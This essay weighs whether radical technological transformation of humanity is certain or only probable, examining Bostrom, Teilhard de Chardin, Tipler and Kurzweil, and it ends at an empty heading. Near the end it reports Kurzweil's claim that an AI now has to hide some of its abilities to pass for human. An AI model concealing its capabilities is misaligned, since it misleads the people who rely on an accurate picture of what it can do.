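# Is the radical transformation of humanity by technology certain or only probable?

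## What counts as transformation, and what "certain" can mean

*The Transhumanist Declaration*, which Baily, Sandberg and colleagues first drew up in 1998, sets out the principles of transhumanism, a movement that aims to use science and technology to overcome ageing, the limits of human intelligence and other biological constraints. The older version opens with a flat prediction: "Humanity will be radically changed by technology in the future." The version that the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist association, adopted in March 2009 opens with the weaker claim that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected by science and technology".

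Some writers on the future of technology hold that a transformation of human life is bound to come. Others call it likely, or say it will follow if research continues or if someone builds a superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field). These claims need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because the same author sometimes makes two of them on one page.

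The older sentence appears in an email headed *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sent on 27 March 1998. Three days later he suggested renaming the text "The Transhumanist Declaration 2.2", and by 8 April a version was on the web. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom printed the same opening from a text he dated to 2002. The April 1998 web version came between these two texts, so it very probably had the sentence too.

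The March draft flatly predicts radical change but does not say what kind. Its next sentence names specific changes, such as redesigning ageing, intellect, suffering and confinement to the Earth, but calls them only feasible. The draft later warns that prohibitions might keep the benefits from arriving and that a war or disaster might end intelligent life, which is hard to reconcile with reading "will be" as strict certainty. The 2009 wording is weaker in two ways. "Stands to be" is less certain than "will be", and "affected" implies less than "changed", since antibiotics profoundly affected humanity but left it recognisably the same.

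Transhumanists were still debating the choice of verb in 1998. In an email of 8 April, headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom wrote that he used to define transhumanism as the philosophy that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limits. He quoted Anders Sandberg's definition, in which the human condition "can be improved", and then announced a new one of his own, in which it "will be dramatically transformed by technology". Den Otter, who like Sandberg helped write the Declaration, replied the next day with several alternatives that describe what transhumanists seek. The definition that Humanity+ now uses, after Max More, refers to the "possibility and desirability" of improving the human condition. Of these definitions, only Bostrom's new one requires a transhumanist to have an opinion about what will happen.

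### How large a change

Neither wording of the Declaration gives a size for the change it has in view. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, does. He calls a state of the world a "posthuman condition" if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than a trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large fraction of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
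- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

Radical transformation here means a change in the basic conditions of human life (lifespan, mental capacity, population, control over experience) as large as the change to what Bostrom calls the posthuman condition. Extinction does not count, because Bostrom treats it as a separate future, alongside recurrent collapse and a permanent plateau.

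The definition does not require altered bodies, since a trillion ordinary people spread across many planets would satisfy it. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ, uses "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that we would no longer call it unambiguously human. Becoming one takes radical changes to brain and body. By these definitions, one heavily enhanced person would be a posthuman being even if the world remained well short of a posthuman condition.

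When Bostrom was writing, there were 6.6 billion people with an average life expectancy of 67 years, so his thresholds require about 150 times as many people or lives about seven and a half times as long. Controlling ageing would be enough to meet the lifespan threshold, since he says that someone who kept the mortality rate of a twenty-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. The population threshold is less extreme than it looks, because the population had already grown about 1,300 times, from some 5 million ten thousand years ago to 6.6 billion, which is far more in proportion than the growth still needed.

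Bostrom admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. Most of the vagueness is in the last item, where somebody has to judge what is comparable, and a generous judgement can make the prediction of transformation true at once. In 1989 the futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, published a list of signs that a person was already in transition to posthumanity. They included plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, frequent travel and in vitro fertilisation. Humanity+ reasonably calls these criteria dubious, since by that standard the change was well under way before most predictions of it were made. A similar problem arises with larger changes. In a 1998 essay, also called *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom writes that speech, writing, printing, engines, medicine and computers have already affected who and what people are. If changes of that size are enough, "humanity will be radically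 changed by technology" predicts only the kind of change that has already happened several times. The 2009 sentence about being "profoundly affected" is close to this already, and hardly anyone would deny it.

### By when

Leaving out a date weakens the claim in the same way. Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of transformation in any one century if it has not already happened, is 1 per cent. The chance that it has happened after *n* centuries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after ten thousand years and over 99 per cent after fifty thousand. Someone who thinks transformation very unlikely in the lifetime of anyone now alive can therefore consistently say that it will happen.

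This arithmetic can fail if the hazard shrinks fast enough, or if something else, such as extinction, may happen first. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of transformation over all future time is only about 2 per cent. If extinction also has a hazard of 1 per cent a century, transformation has only an even chance of coming first, however long one waits. Bostrom accounts for both possibilities. He argues that a civilisation oscillating between collapse and recovery will leave that pattern with probability one, provided that the chance of leaving does not fall towards zero too fast, but that it may leave by dying out.

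Still, there is a good reason to leave dates out, which is that the long run can be easier to predict than the next decade. In Bostrom's analogy, we may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but still know that she will have arrived after five. But a claim without a date is no guide to what will happen this century. The "Technology Postulate" in Bostrom's 1998 essay does include a date. It is the hypothesis that several developments such as superintelligence, greatly extended lifespans and uploading (the transfer of a human mind to a computer), or other changes as profound, will become feasible within about seventy years, or by about 2068. He calls it falsifiable, and it is, but it is weaker than a prediction that these changes will happen, since something can be feasible and never happen.

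### Certain, inevitable, or aimed at

Even once the size and date are settled, an unhedged claim that transformation will come can mean several things. To call it certain is to say that, given what we know, its probability is at or very near one. To call it inevitable is to say that it will happen whatever people choose, within the range of choices open to them. A teleological claim is that history or evolution is directed towards an end and will reach it. People who hold one of these views often hold another, but none of them entails another.

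We can be certain that something will happen even if it isn't inevitable. If a company sold a cheap and safe pill that stopped ageing, anyone could refuse it and any government could ban it, but we could still be nearly sure that enough people would take it to push life expectancy past 500 years. Humanity+ reasons in this way when it says that once people have the option of becoming posthuman, many will choose to explore it unless someone forcibly prevents them. This is a forecast of what people will choose, so it would be wrong if they chose otherwise. The biologist Julian Huxley, apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", wrote in 1957 that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself", as Bostrom records in his history of the movement. One could accept Huxley's "if" and still be quite sure that humanity does wish it.

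An event can also be inevitable when nobody can be certain of it. If a large asteroid had been on course for the Earth in the year 1000, nobody could have stopped it, and nobody would have had any reason to expect it. Similarly, some economic pressure might now be driving humanity towards transformation whatever anyone decides, even if there is little evidence of it.

Something can be certain or inevitable without having a goal. Physicists are about as sure as they are of anything that the entropy of the universe (roughly, its disorder) increases, and no choice of ours will stop it, yet explaining it requires no purpose. Bostrom cites entropy as an example of direction in nature. He sees a direction in human history too, because each generation starts from the useful knowledge that earlier ones accumulated, but he does not infer that history had to go as it did. He allows that if history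 ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or never. People most often mistake a trend for a purpose when they think about evolution, but even an unbroken trend towards complexity is weak evidence of a purpose. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution goes on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while it gradually eliminates every form of being that we care about.

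Even if history has a goal, the outcome need not be certain in the other two senses. History might be going to reach its goal without people having any good evidence that it will, in which case the outcome would not be certain given what we know. It might also reach its goal through free cooperation. A believer in such a goal could say that people will cooperate, but that if they had refused, the goal would not have been reached. On that view, history has a goal, but reaching it is not inevitable.

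### From "if" to "probably"

Most of the careful writing on the subject makes weaker claims than these. A plain probability claim gives a figure, or at least a range, for how likely the outcome is. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which would have refuted a claim of certainty but counts only weakly against Good's claim, because "more probable than not" allows for being wrong almost half the time.

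A conditional claim says that transformation will certainly or probably follow if some stated condition holds. For example, Humanity+ says that "provided civilization continues to prosper, it seems almost inevitable" that people will "sooner or later" have the option of becoming posthuman. This claim is hedged and gives no date, and it predicts only that people will have the option. Bostrom says that if superintelligence, uploading, atom-by-atom manufacturing or something equally revolutionary arrives, the human condition "could clearly be radically transformed", where "could" allows that it might not be. A conditional claim is less informative the more its condition assumes. "If engineers develop everything needed to transform human life, and people use it for that, human life will be transformed" is certainly true but uninformative.

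To get from a conditional claim to an unconditional one, somebody has to say how likely the condition is. Write C for the condition and T for transformation:

P(T) = P(C) × P(T given C) + P(not C) × P(T given not C)

Suppose superintelligence (C) has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by some date. Suppose also that transformation (T) is 95 per cent likely if it arrives and 10 per cent likely, by another route such as biology, if it does not. P(T) is then 0.76 plus 0.02, or 78 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how P(T) depends on P(C). Even if C would almost certainly lead to T, T could still be improbable because C is improbable.

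Even if transformation is certain provided humanity survives, its overall probability can be well below certainty. In *The Future of Humanity* Bostrom recalls a 2002 paper in which he called it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. (An existential disaster is one that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.) If that figure is right, and if such a disaster would strike before any transformation and prevent it, the probability of transformation is at most 75 per cent. The second assumption may be wrong, since a disaster might come after transformation or be the form that transformation takes. The period covered by the 25 per cent is also unclear. Bostrom describes it as having no time limit in this paper, but applies it to this century in a shorter piece with the same title, published the same year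 as a chapter in a philosophy companion. He also reports a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries from the philosopher John Leslie, and no better than even odds of surviving this century from the astronomer Martin Rees, and warns that people who think the threats severe may be more likely to write books about them.

A single condition usually consists of several. Transformation by a particular technology, for example, might require that civilisation survives, research continues, the laws of nature permit the technology, engineers manage to build it, and enough people use it. The last is easy to forget, but as Bostrom points out, obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. If all five are necessary, and each is 95 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent.

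| Probability of each assumption, given the ones before | Three assumptions | Five assumptions | Ten assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The words "given the ones before" are essential. If each of the five is judged separately at 95 per cent, the joint probability could be anywhere from 75 per cent (if no two ever fail together) to 95 per cent (if they always fail together). A sceptic can also unfairly lower the joint probability by splitting an argument into twenty steps and reducing the probability of each a little.

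The 77 per cent is also a minimum if the five assumptions together guarantee transformation, because transformation could come about in some other way. Humanity+ stresses that there are many independent methods by which people might become posthuman, and that if one is blocked they can try another. Two fully independent routes, each with a 77 per cent chance, give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But routes to transformation are rarely fully independent. If both need civilisation to survive and research to continue, and only the other three assumptions are separate for each route, the chance falls to 88 per cent. Adding more routes that share those two assumptions could not raise it above 90 per cent, which is the chance that both shared assumptions hold.

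## Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point and the idea that history has a goal

Someone who thinks history is directed towards an end has less reason to worry about long chains of assumptions. If history is sure to reach that end, every condition needed along the way will hold too, however unlikely it looks by itself. The fullest modern version of this view comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who helped to discover the Peking Man fossils. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in Peking between 1938 and 1940, but Jesuit leaders forbade him to publish his writings, and it came out only after his death. In it, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) argues that evolution is an ascent towards consciousness and will end in a single supreme consciousness, which he calls the Omega Point.

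### From atoms to Omega

Teilhard begins by observing that particles combined into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with nervous systems and brains. He holds that this growth in complexity is a tendency of the whole universe, as basic as its expansion.

He then argues that living things with more complex organisation are more aware, and he defines consciousness as "the specific effect of organised complexity". Since he thinks that nothing wholly new appears in evolution, he concludes that even a molecule has some trace of inner life, too faint to detect. He compares this to relativity, in which a slowly moving body gains mass, but too little to measure.

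Teilhard sees the appearance of human beings as a change of state, like water turning to steam. Once animals could reflect on themselves and foresee their own future, deliberate invention began to take over from chance variation. He thinks that human bodies have changed little since then and that the brain may have reached its organic limits, so evolution now works mainly through culture, research and social organisation. In a later essay, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he calls this a new phase in the evolution of life and rejects the common view that active evolution ended when humans appeared.

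Teilhard calls the layer of thought that people have spread over the planet the "noosphere". Most successful groups of animals split into many species, but humans have remained one, and migration and better communications keep bringing their cultures together. Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to the English edition, explains that because the Earth is a sphere, spreading ideas meet each other, whereas on an endless plain they could spread outwards for ever and stay thin. As a result, people think in closer and closer connection.

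Teilhard extrapolates from this to the end of the process. He argues that because space and time contain and produce consciousness, they must be "of a convergent nature" and come together at a point somewhere ahead. All separate minds will join there without dissolving into one another, because he believes union makes its members more distinct, as it does with the cells of a body. Humanity will then abandon its foothold on the planet. He expects this to take an immense time, since earlier layers of animal life lasted, by his estimate, an average of eighty million years or more, and mankind has barely begun.

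The Omega Point would easily count as a posthuman condition under the open-ended last item on Bostrom's list. But technology only helps to bring it about. Teilhard foresees a world that spends more on telescopes and atom smashers than on bombs, and he wants people to take control of their own heredity through what he calls a "nobly human form of eugenics". He doubts that they will ever settle other planets. If his argument is sound, a transformation is certain, but we learn little from it about which technologies will contribute or when.

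### How a goal differs from a direction

To show that history has a direction, it is enough to show that something has been increasing. Someone who claims that history has a goal has to name an end state and give some reason to think history would reach it despite obstacles. A river has a direction because water runs downhill, but it will end in a salt flat as readily as in the sea. A homing pigeon has a goal, which explains why it takes a different route to the same loft when it is released in a different place.

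Teilhard claims that history is being drawn towards a goal, Omega, that already exists. He calls Omega the "Prime Mover ahead" and says it has been drawing matter towards mind from the start, so it cannot be merely a future outcome. He also argues that people cannot love something impersonal or remote in time, so an Omega that lay only in the future could not draw them together. Finally, he argues that whatever rests on the Earth will perish with it, so a lasting Omega has to be independent of the Earth.

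Teilhard is also sure that nothing will stop humanity from reaching its goal. He says that a comet, an epidemic or a war could destroy humanity in theory, but that we have "higher reasons for being sure" that this will not happen. In his view, humanity must reach the goal "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly", through chance and free choice. He considers the outcome certain but not inevitable, because he thinks people could refuse it but is sure they won't.

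He sometimes makes weaker claims. In another essay, *Some Reflections on Progress*, he says that we can advance much further "provided" we know where progress lies and resolve to take the right road. Even in the book, he writes at one point that the universe "should", "if we are faithful", end in some lasting perfection. He adds that the belief that the universe has a direction at all is "strictly undemonstrable to science". This is a large concession, because he asks in the preface that the book be read as a scientific treatise.

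Teilhard does propose a check on his hypothesis. If Omega already exists, its influence should be visible somewhere, and he finds it in Christianity, with its doctrine of a personal God who unites all things and its practice of universal love. But he admits that he would never have proposed the hypothesis if he had not found the model for it in his own faith, so Omega and Christian doctrine would match whether or not Omega exists.

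### Tipler's physics

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, tried to replace faith with physics in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). His later paper *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) outlines and updates the argument. Tipler keeps the name "Omega Point" but uses it for the final singularity, the single point into which a collapsing universe would shrink.

Our descendants, whether biological or mechanical, must first spread beyond the Earth, because the Sun will swallow it within six billion years. Tipler calculates that self-copying probes could reach every star system in the galaxy within 100 million years, even with present rockets. He expects intelligent life to then take apart planets and stars for materials and energy.

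Tipler argues that life could go on without end only in a collapsing universe. Gravitational energy is negative, and in a closed universe (one of finite volume) it exactly balances all the other energy. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the energy available to life grows without limit. Life could use this energy to think faster and faster. If each thought took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into twice the time of the first, so a civilisation could have endless experience in the finite time before the collapse ended.

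This makes endless life possible. To show that it is required, Tipler needs a further argument:

1. Quantum mechanics is "unitary", which means that the complete state of the universe at any one time fixes its state at every other time. No information ever disappears.
2. Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole would destroy information if it evaporated completely. In a universe that expanded for ever, black holes would do so. The universe must therefore stop expanding and collapse.
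3. If the collapsing universe had event horizons (boundaries that light from beyond can never cross), there would be a limit on its entropy. Tipler's more technical paper, *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), gives the limit as S ≤ constant × R², where S is the entropy and R the radius. As R shrank to zero, S would have to fall to zero as well, but the second law of thermodynamics does not allow entropy to fall. So there can be no event horizons.
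4. A collapse without event horizons is infinitely improbable unless something steers it. Life could do so, by nudging the universe so that light can circle it in one direction after another, and Tipler knows of nothing else that could. So life must be present at the end.

The technical paper is slightly more cautious about the last step, since it says only that life "almost certainly must be present".

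Tipler also calls unitarity a form of teleology, because it lets us work out earlier states of the universe from later ones as well as the reverse. But the final state of the universe would still determine every earlier one if humanity died out next year, and nobody would call our extinction the goal of history. Any support this physics gives to the idea that we will survive comes from the four-step argument.

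That argument depends on several laws being exactly true in conditions no one has observed. At a conference, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that he and many other physicists do not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler replied that they still have to explain how information gets out of a black hole, and that only his own solution needs no new laws. But when well-tested theories conflict under extreme conditions, physicists usually conclude that at least one is incomplete. Nobody has a tested theory of what happens when a universe shrinks to a point, so it is much too early to infer that life must intervene to keep the theories consistent.

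### An accelerating universe

In 1998 Adam Riess and other astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The philosopher Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), counts this against Tipler's Omega Point theory, which assumes that the universe will collapse. The simplest explanation of the acceleration is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every volume of space that drives the expansion. Because matter thins out as space grows and this energy does not, its share of the total, 73 per cent by Tipler's figures, would keep rising, and gravity would never reverse the expansion. Tipler accepts that if the acceleration continues for ever, intelligent life will eventually die out and his theory is false.

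Tipler replies that our descendants will stop the acceleration. On his account, the universe's expansion is accelerating because there is more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) from settling into its lowest energy state. Future civilisations will want to turn matter entirely into energy, because fusion like the Sun's releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy in matter. Once they have used up enough matter, the Higgs field will settle, the acceleration will stop and the universe will collapse. This has to happen everywhere, but a civilisation that sets out from one planet can travel no further than about 10 billion light years. Tipler concludes that there must be other intelligent species, roughly one for each region of that size.

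The reply is ingenious, but life now has to cause the collapse that it previously only had to exploit. Nobody knows how to carry out the necessary process, and civilisations some 10 billion light years apart would all have to contribute. Tipler does suggest a fairly easy test of the physics. If he is right, the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang should pass through poorly conducting filters more readily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature. A positive result would support his explanation of the acceleration, but it would not be evidence that anyone will end it.

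In a 2013 interview quoted by Krüger (2021) in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Tipler said that the final singularity requires a "singularity in computer science", which would come before 2100. He expected artificial intelligence of at least human level, and human minds copied into computers, to replace human bodies. His cosmology doesn't imply that date, because if life only needs to be ready for a collapse billions of years away, it could just as well develop such machines a million years from now. Tipler bases the date on a separate judgement that the necessary hardware probably exists already. Krüger contrasts this approach with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates from past trends, although his six epochs of history also end with intelligence filling the universe.

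### Whether evolution has a main line

The biologist Peter Medawar, in a 1961 review also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, thought the greater part of Teilhard's book nonsense. He complains at length about the style but also raises serious objections to the reasoning. One is that Teilhard borrows words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" from physics and uses them as metaphors, as if they kept their scientific meaning. Teilhard divides energy into a "tangential" kind, which physicists measure, and a "radial" or psychic kind, which increases with complexity. Medawar suggests that the nearest respectable idea to radial energy is information content, since a fertilised human egg contains richer instructions than a bacterium. But an amount of information is not an amount of consciousness, so the long growth of complexity before brains existed is no evidence that mind was growing too.

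Medawar also objects to how Teilhard selects his evidence. Teilhard says that the growth of nervous systems "proves that evolution has a direction", but Medawar points out that this pattern holds in only some lines of descent, since plants have no nervous systems and insects fit it badly. He concludes that science does not support the idea of a main track or "privileged axis" in evolution.

Huxley defended the book as bold speculation from "a massive array of fact", and some of those facts are solid. The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, and Medawar concedes that evolution often brings greater organisation. But the maximum complexity can rise even if evolution has no tendency to increase complexity. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained that life began about as simple as it could be,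 so it could only move towards greater complexity. Suppose that a lineage's complexity goes up or down by one unit at each step, with equal chances, and cannot fall below zero. A typical lineage will be roughly 10 units up after 100 steps and 100 units up after 10,000, although nothing favours complexity at any step. Gould pointed out that most living things are still bacteria, which is easier to explain if life spread out from a simple beginning than if something has been pulling it towards complexity.

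Even if evolution does tend upward, it need not have a summit. The whole numbers go up without ever reaching a largest one, and other rising quantities level off or fall back. Teilhard nevertheless infers from the ascent that evolution should "culminate forwards in some sort of supreme consciousness", and Medawar treats this as the point where the science ends and the metaphysics begins. The crowding of people on a round planet need not end in unity either, since neighbours fight as well as cooperate. Teilhard saw this difficulty, and asked why there was so much "mounting repulsion and hatred" if the universe was pressing people together. He answered that they had not yet accepted a personal source of love above them. This implies that people will unite once they accept Omega, but it gives no independent reason to expect that they will.

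### Replaying the tape of life

Gould's better-known argument is that minds like ours did not have to appear. *Wonderful Life* (1989) is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about half a billion years old that preserves many strange animals that left no descendants. Gould argued that nobody watching at the time could have predicted which animals would survive. He thought that if the tape of life were rewound to that point and run again, different animals would probably survive by luck, and anything like human intelligence would be very unlikely to evolve.

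Several founders of modern evolutionary theory had reached a similar conclusion. Tipler reports that Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence on Earth is confined to the chordates, the group that includes the vertebrates, and would not have arisen without them. Francisco Ayala estimated the chance that an intelligent species will evolve on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life at less than 10 to the power of minus one million. The visible universe could contain at most about 10²⁸ such planets. Ayala's exact figure deserves little trust, because it assumes that the genetic changes available to natural selection are essentially random and that very few paths lead to intelligence, and the second assumption is the point in dispute. But our existence does not refute the estimate, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such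 planets are.

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould had admired, argued against the assumption that evolution could take many equally good paths, most fully in *Life's Solution* (2003). His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes built like cameras, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Bats and dolphins both navigate by echoes. If only a few designs work well, it matters much less which animals survive a disaster, because the survivors' descendants will evolve the same designs. Conway Morris thought this applied to intelligence too, and that something like humans was almost inevitable once life had begun.

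Convergence seriously weakens Gould's case about eyes and echolocation, but it weakens his case about human intelligence less. Crows, dolphins and apes show that cleverness has evolved more than once, but only one lineage has produced science and machines. Teilhard insists that life has crossed the threshold of reflection "once and once only". If he is right, he cannot use repeated evolution to show that the crossing was bound to happen.

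Even if Conway Morris were right and every replay of evolution produced minds like ours, evolution would have a strong tendency but not necessarily a destination. Eyes have evolved many times because they help animals in the light, and fish that moved into dark caves have lost them. The tendency depends on local conditions and can reverse. The replays would also stop once minds appear, so we could not learn from them whether those minds go on to merge, colonise the galaxy, stagnate or kill themselves off. Similarly, inventions that several societies made independently, such as farming, are evidence of what people tend to discover but not of where those discoveries will eventually lead.

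### What the teleological claim must assume

Anyone who believes history has a goal therefore has to assume that something directs the process, beyond natural selection and the chance spread of life from a simple start. Teilhard says this is Omega, and Tipler says it is the consistency of the laws of physics. Neither has evidence for his claim that does not assume much of his theory.

Extinction must also be impossible, or so improbable that we can ignore it. Teilhard argues that when a person dies there is always another to take their place, but that no other species could replace humanity. The palaeontologist Matthew had suggested that another thinking branch would soon grow, and Teilhard answers that Matthew could not say from where. Since humanity is irreplaceable, its early death would mean that the universe had "committed abortion upon itself", which Teilhard dismisses as absurd. But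 being irreplaceable does not protect humanity from a comet, and it makes the goal more fragile. Even with a constant extinction risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting the eighty million years of Teilhard's comparison. Tipler concedes that evolutionary biology gives no reason to expect intelligence to survive indefinitely, since almost every species has died out, and he bases his confidence on physics alone.

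Finally, there must be an end state that we can identify in advance, or nobody could tell whether history was approaching it. Tipler's is definite enough for astronomical evidence to count against it. Teilhard offers two pictures that he calls almost contradictory. In one, people conquer disease, hunger and hatred and reach Omega in peace. In the other, evil grows alongside good until humanity splits, and only part of it reaches Omega. In a 1960 review quoted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), the philosopher Michael Polanyi complained that the book defines human destiny so vaguely that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm. Huxley, who admired the book, suggested that it might have been better to think of Omega as a new state of organisation rather than a truly final one. That is easier to believe, but it means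 history has a direction without having a goal.

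## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil also expects intelligence to fill the universe. He argues that progress speeds up because each advance makes the next one easier, and he does not claim that anything is drawing history towards a goal. If this acceleration is a law, transformation could be as certain as Teilhard thought, even without such a goal.

Kurzweil built early machines for reading print and recognising speech. He thought most inventions fail because of bad timing, so in the 1970s he began studying trends in order to design products for the technology that would exist when they came out. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extended this work into a theory of all evolution, biological and technological. He therefore expects a "Singularity", a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

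### How the law works

Kurzweil argues that each stage of evolution produces methods that the next stage uses. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record designs that worked. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now use existing computers to design new ones. Because better tools make it faster to build even better ones, he concludes that progress is exponential, growing by a constant factor in each period rather than by a constant amount.

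Kurzweil adds a second kind of feedback. When a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. He calls the result "double exponential" growth.

No single technology can grow like this for long. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) explains how another technology takes over. As the old one matures, investors fund possible successors, and usually one of them already has a small market. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes during the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were selling well in portable radios. The exponential curve is the sum of many S-curves, each beginning as another flattens.

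The 2001 essay gives a simple model of this for computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so W = W₀e^(abt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, as e^(ct), knowledge accumulates faster still:

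dW/dt = abe^(ct)W, so W = W₀ exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is the double exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints reduces to a constant raised to the power of t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to the result he wants.)

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He bases it on a different measure, the rate of "paradigm shift", or fundamental change in technical methods, which he thinks doubles every decade.

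This number comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives just under 20 years for the whole twentieth century, matching the figure in Kurzweil's 2004 article, although his 2001 essay has 25. It also produces his claim that the next hundred years' worth of progress would take only 25 years, since the first two decades contribute 20 and 40 years and half of the third contributes another 40.

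If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. This correction changes the total much less than the doubling time does. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

A year of progress is also hard to define. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, supports his claim of acceleration with charts of milestones, in which the gap between events shrinks from two billion years (from the origin of life to complex cells) to fourteen years (from the personal computer to the World Wide Web). To show that the pattern does not depend on his own choices, he combines fifteen lists from different sources. This reduces the effect of individual quirks but does not remove a bias that all the lists share, since people who compile them know far more about recent events and divide them more finely. The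 axes also contribute to the slope. Each chart plots the time from an event to the next one against the time from that event to the present, and since the next event has already happened, the first number can never be larger than the second.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly criticised these charts, citing the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of one of them. If the line continued towards the present, paradigm shifts would soon arrive days and then minutes apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid", arguing that one may extend a straight line only when time is on an ordinary scale and the growing quantity is on a logarithmic one. He is right, but the milestone charts then show at most that change has accelerated. His forecasts have to rest on other data, chiefly the price of computing.

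### The six epochs and the two dates

In the 2005 book Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms
2. Biology, with information in DNA
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons
4. Technology, with information in hardware and software
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, when the Singularity begins
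6. "The Universe Wakes Up", when intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation

Kurzweil calls the last of these "the destiny of the universe", which sounds like Teilhard. But in the 2001 essay he insists that words such as "destiny" are "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". His reason for the predictions is economic. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, nobody would take a version two generations old, and some competitors that fell behind went out of business. He says we would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition" to stop this process.

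Kurzweil argues that this transformation is inevitable. In his 2001 essay he refers to "the inevitable emergence of computers" that match and then exceed the human brain, and in his 2005 book he recalls that his first book had presented a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". Yet he also warns in the 2001 essay of engineered diseases and of tiny robots that copy themselves out of control. He expects constructive uses to prevail, but this is a judgement about the balance of risks and does not follow from the law of accelerating returns.

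Kurzweil bases his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He multiplies a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He calculated from his price curve that $1,000 would buy this much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049. He adds that hardware is not enough, and expects much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

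By 2002 Kurzweil had settled on two dates. In 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person. The Singularity would follow in about 2045, because biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields would need longer to mature. He has kept both dates. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, the New Republic's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as writing: "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045." *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that the book also keeps 2029 as the date for human-level computers. According to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), from the Hungarian news site ma.hu, he still held to both dates in September 2026.

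The 2029 date looks much more plausible now than it did in 1999, when many experts thought it far too early. According to The New Republic, Kurzweil writes in the new book that an AI now has to hide some of its abilities to pass for human. But the later date depends on far more than AI, since he expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers.

His record on medicine is worse. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade. By 2026, ma.hu reports, he had moved the predicted date to the early 2030s, about twenty years later than the original.

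### More's surge

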